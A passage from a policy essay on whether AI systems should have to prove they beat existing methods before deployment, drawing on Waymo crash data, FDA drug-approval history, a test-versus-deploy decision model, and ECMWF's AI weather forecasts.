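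Even then, a count of deaths will include some that no driver could have prevented. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Counting such crashes is fair as long as researchers do the same for human drivers, but with so few deaths, one or two could change the result.

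### Which human driver to beat

The averages for human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human-driver standard "way too low". Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, makes the opposite complaint, that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

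The average driver is the right comparison for predicting whether driverless cars will make the roads safer if those cars replace average drivers, but they may replace safer or more dangerous ones. Someone who takes a robotaxi home from a bar might otherwise have driven drunk, while someone who takes one to work might have driven carefully or used a human-driven taxi. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing its crash rate with those of taxis and ride-hailing services.

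A sober and attentive driver is a better standard for judging a driverless car. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. If taking drunk drivers off the road prevented all of those crashes, the death rate would fall to about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and a car would need to drive about 466 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate. Nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Waymo instead uses simulations to compare its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.

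Waymo's lead is large enough that the missing data may not matter much. Even if attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes as average ones, Waymo's 183 would still be 64% fewer than theirs. A car that was only 10% or 20% safer than average could easily be more dangerous than a sober driver, so the choice of which drivers to compare it with would matter far more.

Driverless cars can also be compared with people driving modern cars. Automatic emergency braking, which is available in cars people already buy, halves the number of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes, according to Waymo. It therefore prevents roughly one crash in eight.

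The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this harder comparison using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with safety aids. These figures imply that the recent models had 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average. A driverless car with 10% fewer claims than average would therefore probably have more claims than a recent model driven by a person.

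### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to draw up safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without self-driving vehicles.

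The Act leaves ministers to decide how a company can demonstrate this. They can't rely on crash rates alone because data on careful drivers is missing, so they will probably need scenario tests as well. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping already includes a model of how quickly a competent driver would react when another car cuts in. In June 2025 the British government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, and to allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

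The United States has no equivalent national test. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and carmakers themselves certify that their cars comply. The regulator can demand a recall if it finds a defect, but a company doesn't have to prove beforehand that its car drives as well as a person.

States set their own conditions for driverless services, mostly without requiring a comparison with human drivers. Arizona asks companies to certify that their cars can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. A 2025 Texas law requires commercial services to get state authorisation, based on similar assurances. California is stricter and issues separate permits for testing and deployment. To deploy, a company must certify that it has concluded from its own tests that the cars are safe, but it doesn't have to show that they crash less often than human drivers.

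American regulators would currently struggle to enforce a comparison, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the federal data aren't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage by month and location, and separate the miles driven with a human supervisor from those without. They counted 41 police-reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars, almost two-thirds of Waymo's total, but couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate because they had no suitable mileage data.

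## What a proof-first rule costs and how the cost can be reduced

While a regulator waits for proof that a driverless car is safer than a human driver, people may die in crashes that the car would have avoided. Waiting for proof can also harm people in hospitals and benefits offices. The expected harm depends on how likely the product is to work, how long the test takes, and how long the product would have stayed in use. A regulator can often reduce this harm by collecting the evidence with less delay.

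### Two errors and unequal blame

A regulator can approve a harmful product or block a beneficial one. Either error can kill people, but the first attracts far more blame.

The best evidence for this comes from American drug regulation. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the 1970s, as saying that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise drug approvals that the agency hadn't tried to count them. He said the agency couldn't find a single hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Patients who die for lack of an unapproved drug usually never hear of it, while patients injured by an approved drug can testify, and reporters can trace their injuries to a decision.

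Officials seem to respond to this. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, written by critics of the agency, describes a supervisor who agreed that the evidence for a drug was compelling but would not approve it yet. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". One story from a hostile source proves little, but it fits Schmidt's account.

Blame may work differently for AI because the people it harms can be hard to identify. When early mammography software caused false alarms, no woman could tell whether she would have been called back without it. Seidman points out that a bias towards visible victims leads to too little protection when the victims can't be identified. Also, the person deciding whether to use AI is often a manager who has promised savings rather than a regulator who fears a hearing. Even if critics are right that the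 FDA was too cautious about drugs, that doesn't mean hospitals and government agencies are too cautious about AI.

### The drug-lag debate

Until 1962 an American drug company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress added the requirement to show that a drug worked after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market because it had not been adequately tested.

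In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new law did more harm than good. He reasoned that if doctors had been buying many useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned from experience. He compared sales soon after launch with sales four years later and found little difference. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year by reducing purchases of ineffective drugs. He estimated that it also caused yearly losses of $300–400 million from fewer new drugs and less information about them, and $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

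Peltzman's method assumes that doctors find out within four years whether a drug works, which is doubtful. Without a controlled study, a doctor who sees some patients recover and others not can't easily tell how much the drug contributed. The FDA also replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. Peltzman had allowed for this by modelling how drug development responded to demand, and found that the relationship changed after the law.

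The pharmacologist William Wardell found that Britain introduced more new drugs than the United States between 1962 and 1971, that British doctors considered them important, and that the additional side effects were modest. In 1973 the FDA told a Senate committee that Americans lacked no significant drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman calls this close to a tautology, because the FDA counted a drug as known to be effective only if the evidence was good enough for approval.

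The following year Richard Crout, the head of the FDA's drug bureau, withdrew that claim. He accepted that some foreign drugs were improvements and that the law's standards inevitably caused some delay, but he opposed repealing them. The law wasn't the only cause of delay. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with power over heart drugs thought there were already enough of them, and the agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. A better-run agency could have avoided that delay without lowering its standard of proof.

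Practolol, one of the drugs in dispute, shows how hard it was to say who was right. This heart drug, sold in Britain, suited some asthma patients who couldn't take the American alternative. But it later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

#### Faster reviews since 1992

In 1992 Congress let drug companies pay fees to fund quicker reviews, and the FDA agreed to deadlines. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

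Counting the harm from the painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, may reverse that result, because the harm from one widely used product can outweigh the benefits of many good decisions. A team led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, about 44% of them fatal. The lower figure implies nearly 39,000 deaths. If each person who died lost only ten years, the total would be about 390,000 years of life, more than Philipson and colleagues' highest estimate of the gain. Another FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as the product of a model, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market.

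Deadlines may also have made decisions worse. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA approved many drugs just before a deadline, and that these drugs had more safety problems later. The FDA had found mistakes in an earlier version of this research, but Carpenter corrected them and kept his conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

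The United States no longer lags behind other countries in getting new drugs to patients. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* reports that 32 of the 46 novel drugs the agency approved in 2025 reached Americans first. Comparing regulators with each other can't show whether all of them are too slow.

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) cites the fast approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 as an example of the enormous benefits of speed. But those vaccines had gone through randomised trials with tens of thousands of people, and much of the time saved came from running steps in parallel. The example therefore supports faster testing more than deployment without testing.

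The right standard of proof also varies with the disease. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the threshold that would minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, and below 2.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

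### A model of when to wait

A simple model can help compare testing first with deploying now. Suppose an AI tool has probability p of being better than the existing method. If it is better, it helps b people a year, and if it is worse, it harms h people a year. It will be in use for H years before being replaced, and a perfect trial would delay deployment by d years.

A hospital that deploys the tool at once can expect a total benefit of

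pbH − (1 − p)hH

If the hospital tests first, it never uses a bad tool, but it gets d fewer years from a good one:

pb(H − d)

Testing first is the better choice when the second amount is larger, which simplifies to

p < hH ÷ (hH + bd)

Suppose the tool would help 100 people a year if it is better than the existing method and harm 80 a year if it is worse, and the trial takes a year. If the tool would be in use for ten years, the hospital should test first unless it is more than 89% sure that the tool is better. If the tool would be in use for only two years, that threshold falls to 62%.

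At 75% confidence, for example, the hospital should test the ten-year tool first, because it can expect to help 675 people by testing first and 550 by deploying at once. It should deploy the two-year tool at once, because it can expect to help 110 people that way and 75 by testing first. A year's delay uses up half the life of the two-year tool but only a tenth of the life of the ten-year tool. Fast replacement therefore weakens the case for waiting, unless the trial also provides evidence about the tool's successors.

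The basic model leaves out the cost of the trial, the chance that the trial gives the wrong answer, and the possibility of withdrawing a bad tool later. The table shows how each would change the limit. Its last row covers a tool that does little damage if it fails.

| Assumption | Limit if used for 10 years | Limit if used for 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 89% | 62% |
| The trial uses money that could have helped 50 other people | 83% | 42% |
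| The trial rejects 20% of good tools and passes 5% of bad ones | 73% | 57% |
| The hospital withdraws a bad tool after one year | 44% | 44% |
| A bad tool harms 10 people a year instead of 80 | 50% | 17% |

The option to withdraw a tool later matters most when the tool would otherwise stay in use for many years. If a hospital would notice harm within a year and stop using the tool, it has much less reason to test first. But that requires someone to measure results, and the first large study of mammography software in ordinary clinics appeared nine years after the software was approved.

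The model also requires a realistic value for p, and a vendor will probably put it close to 100%. Of the three commercial AI warning scores tested at Yale, only one clearly beat the nurses' paper chart, so a hospital that picked one at random would have had a one-in-three chance of an improvement.

### Costs besides delay

**Trials cost money, and the amount varies widely.** The Oxford chatbot trial paid its participants a few thousand pounds in total, while England's new mammography trial will cost millions. A proof-first rule can also increase paperwork. According to Seidman, the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. These were different products, so the law explains only part of the increase.

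**Large companies can afford trials more easily.** A £10 million trial adds £10,000 per customer for a company that sells to 1,000 hospitals, but £500,000 per customer for one that sells to 20. Evidence from drug regulation suggests that such barriers matter. Mulligan found that after the United States made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Easier entry also discouraged the development of new drugs, but he estimates that consumers gained more than they lost. Public bodies can reduce the disadvantage for small AI companies by paying for trials that test several products at once.

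**People use something else while they wait.** Mulligan argues that any estimate of a drug rule's effects has to include the untested treatments, many of them not regulated by the FDA, that people use before the agency approves a drug. Doctors who consult general-purpose chatbots without their employer's permission are doing something similar. If a hospital bans a supervised AI tool until a trial is complete, some of its patients may get unsupervised AI instead of no AI.

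**Poor existing methods can stay in use untested if only new products need proof.** Courts were already using COMPAS when researchers showed that two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending as well as it did. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for testing old methods, or by approving a new product when it is at least as good as the old method and the old method has no evidence behind it.

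### Running the AI beside the old system

Shadow running is often the cheapest way to compare an AI system with an existing one on live cases. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, did something similar with its AI forecasts. Its older model uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while its AI model, AIFS, learned from decades of past weather. ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day in a test phase before making it operational in February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

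Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to testing AI against an existing method. A forecast doesn't change the weather, and everyone finds out within days whether it was right. According to ECMWF (2025), its AI and physics models start from the same estimate of current conditions, based on about 60 million observations, and an AI forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics one. The centre was already paying for the physics model, so adding the AI cost little.

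Neither model was better on every measure. AIFS was up to 20% better than the physics model on many of them, but *AIFS* (2024) had already shown that it predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better and their strength worse. *AIFS-TC* (2026) found that AIFS's wind-speed forecasts for 70 storms in 2025 were wrong by 28.9 knots on average and almost always too low. An error that large can make a category 3 hurricane look like a category 1. A simple correction cut the error to 10.8 knots, about as good as the leading systems. A forecaster who had looked only at average scores might have missed the problem and how easily it could be fixed.

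The AI's results also varied from one event to another. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* (Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan) reports that AIFS predicted a roughly once-in-a-century snowfall on the American Gulf Coast four days ahead. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compares a newer version, which produces a range of possible forecasts, with its physics-based counterpart. The AI predicted the temperatures in a French heatwave more accurately. When a storm dropped up to 446 mm of rain on the Alps in a day, both systems predicted too little, and the AI's forecasts were further off.

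ECMWF kept its physics-based system when it made the newer AI version operational in July 2025 "to run side by side" with it (ECMWF), and it upgraded both in May 2026 (ECMWF (2026)). The AI also depends on the physics-based system for its starting conditions and some of its training data.

#### Disagreement about extreme weather

Since then, researchers have disagreed about whether AI can forecast weather more extreme than anything in its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading AI models on weather from 2020, including more than 160,000 local heat records. Most of the AI models had smaller errors overall than ECMWF's physics model, but the physics model did better on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models' errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin.

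Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, consider that comparison unfair. Developers had trained those AI models to minimise squared error, which pushes a model to predict the average of all plausible outcomes, and that average is almost always milder than a record. The physics model produces one possible outcome, which may be extreme. They therefore used heat records from 2022 to compare AI systems that produce many possible forecasts with a physics system that does the same. They also tested the physics forecasts after a standard statistical correction based on past errors.

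| Forecast | Improvement over the uncorrected physics system in predicting records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | – | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

Both AI systems beat the corrected physics forecasts. But the correction alone achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement, and the corrected forecasts completely missed about as few records. A study that compared AI only with uncorrected physics forecasts would have credited the AI with gains that weather services can get, and often already get, from ordinary statistics.

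The choice of scoring rule can also change which model wins. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the same forecasts in several ways. The physics model tended to win when they counted only the times a record occurred. But that rule ignores false alarms, so a forecaster could score well by predicting extreme weather every day. The AI models generally won under rules that also penalised false alarms. One of those rules can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, which favours forecasts that are cautious about predicting extremes. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the study that favoured physics, also co-wrote this paper.

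The result of a comparison also depends on the record of past weather used to score the forecasts. Weather isn't measured everywhere, so researchers use estimates that combine observations with a model. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that AI systems usually beat physics-based models on record heat and cold, but that their advantage on wind shrank for more extreme records and longer forecasts. When they re-examined older AI models, changing only the estimate of past weather could reverse the ranking. A comparison requirement should therefore fix the scoring rule and reference data in advance, as well as the comparator.

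#### Where shadow running fails

Few other uses of AI have the advantages of weather forecasting. Shadow running can't show what a jailed defendant would have done if released, whether an uninvestigated benefit claim contained an error, or how staff will react to the AI. Human reactions were the weak point in the trials of chatbots and mammography software.

Delay can still harm patients when a hospital tests an AI system silently, with its output hidden from staff. If the system correctly warns that a patient is getting worse, nobody treating the patient sees the warning. The hospital should decide beforehand how long the test will last and what result would end it early.

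### Randomised rollout

Few organisations can introduce a new system everywhere at once. If they choose at random who gets it first, the others form a fair comparison group. Penda Health's trial in Nairobi worked roughly like this, with some clinical officers receiving the AI tool and others continuing without it.

A randomised rollout also reduces the harm from delay, because some people benefit during the test. Suppose half the patients in the model hospital get the tool during the trial year, and that giving it to every patient would help 100 people a year if it works or harm 80 if it doesn't. For a tool that would be used for ten years, the rollout is better than either making everyone wait or giving everyone the tool immediately if the chance that it works is between 44% and 94%. For a tool that would be used for two years, the range is 44% to 71%. Both ranges assume that the rollout's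 results are as reliable as those of an ordinary trial.

They may be less reliable because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × the share of variation that lies between clinics

If a trial randomises 40 clinics with 1,000 patients each, and only 1% of the variation in outcomes is between clinics, the design effect is about 11. The 40,000 patients then provide as much information as about 3,600 patients randomised individually. Adding clinics helps much more than adding patients at the same clinics.

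In Nairobi, randomising staff instead of clinics left the two groups' patients spread unevenly across the clinics, which made the results harder to interpret. Staff who share a clinic can also pass on what they learn from the tool to colleagues who don't have it. The comparison ends once everyone has the tool, so a six-month rollout can't be used to measure effects that take five years to appear. An organisation can keep a small random group on the old method for longer, but this becomes hard to defend if the early results are good.

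### Conditional approval

Conditional approval like the kind NICE gives some AI tools was proposed for some drugs in the 1970s. Seidman describes a Senate bill that would have created a "conditional release" stage, during which only approved doctors could use these drugs, and only for approved purposes.

The FDA has used a version of this, called accelerated approval, since 1992. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but requires a further trial to confirm that patients are better off. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff published a review of these approvals for cancer drugs in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. Of 46 approvals granted between 2013 and 2017, the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to full approval and companies had withdrawn ten (22%). The other seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.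 Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%).

The companies withdrew some drugs, and most cases reached a decision. But the FDA gave full approval to at least nine drugs without that kind of benefit, and the waits were long. Few AI products stay the same for six years, so evidence that took this long would usually describe software no longer in use.

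Conditional approval also weakens a company's incentive to complete the confirming trial, because it can already sell its product and a bad result can only reduce its sales. In late 2022 Congress partly addressed this by allowing the FDA to require that the trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. A regulator could go further by making the approval expire automatically, so that a company with no evidence has to ask for an extension.

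A regulator may also gradually relax its standards. *NICE and Fair?*, a study of NICE's methods from 1999 to 2018, found that NICE had become more lenient about evidence. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* describes the result as faster access to new medicines with less confidence about what they do. This trade-off may be reasonable, but only if someone later checks whether the medicines worked.

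### Use only in research

A stricter option is to allow a product only within a study, as NICE decided for chest X-ray software. University of York health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues set out when this makes sense in *Informing a decision framework* (2012), a report on NICE's decisions. They argue that a product can look like good value on current evidence and still be one that should be used only in research.

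Approving a product can prevent the study that would test it. Once Medicare was paying for mammography software and most clinics had it, few would have agreed to go without it for a trial. If future patients would gain more from the evidence than current patients would lose by waiting, the health service should hold the product back until the study is done.

The other reason to wait for evidence is that some of the money spent on adoption can't be recovered. Suppose a hospital spends £200,000 connecting an AI system to its records and expects a benefit worth £50,000 a year, so that it would break even after four years. If a trial shows after two years that the system doesn't work, the hospital has lost at least £100,000, even counting two years of the expected benefit. If installation cost almost nothing and the trial could continue after approval, Claxton and colleagues' reasoning would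 support approving the product and studying it in use.

A decision to allow an AI system only in research produces evidence only if someone pays for a suitable study. Without a study, it has the same effect as a rejection. A research exemption can also become a loophole. Before 1962, American companies could hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took these tablets early in pregnancy. A research exemption for AI needs a limit on the number of people involved, a written study plan and an end date. Otherwise, companies could use it to deploy a product widely without showing that it beats existing methods.

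### Who should have to prove what

*An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, makes one of the best-known arguments for requiring approval before use. Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. Less dangerous algorithms would face lighter rules, such as a requirement to disclose how they work. He thought courts would struggle to deal with the harm afterwards because it can be hard to determine why a complex algorithm failed or who was responsible.

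*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds that debates about AI policy often assume the products work. The paper collects many examples of deployed systems that didn't. If such failures are common, p in the model is often low, and a regulator should want evidence before discussing how to share the benefits.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, makes a stronger objection to systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do. It identifies recurring flaws, such as predicting something easier to measure than what the decision-maker cares about, and argues that better engineering often can't fix them. On this view, beating the old method's accuracy would not be enough to justify using such a system. The paper also offers questions for challenging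 anyone who proposes one.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, takes the opposite position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He argues that society can deal with most problems as they appear, through lawsuits, competition and targeted rules. In his view, a policy based on worst cases would prevent benefits that nobody could have predicted, and people wouldn't notice what they had missed.

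Much of the disagreement between Thierer and Tutt concerns the table row where the hospital withdraws a bad tool after a year. Thierer's default works well if people notice harm quickly and can stop it easily. That may be true of an app that crashes or a chatbot that gives obviously foolish answers. It is less likely for a welfare algorithm, because the people it wrongly flags may not know that it exists. Thierer's approach also needs someone to collect evidence after deployment, and makers of medical AI have had little reason to do so.

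Tutt's approach has trouble with products that are hard to define. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would be a poor fit for the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A drug is a fixed product with a stated use, whereas developers keep changing such a model, other companies build on it, and nobody can list all the ways it might do harm. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators first learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests, rather than leave these models alone.

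Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a general licensing system in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think restricting who may develop powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies and make society more fragile, and they would rather strengthen the institutions that use AI and are exposed to its failures. They add that a good rule can speed up adoption by clarifying what businesses may do. Their view is compatible with requiring proof for a bail algorithm or a cancer detector, because that rule would apply to a particular use and developers would not need permission to build a model.
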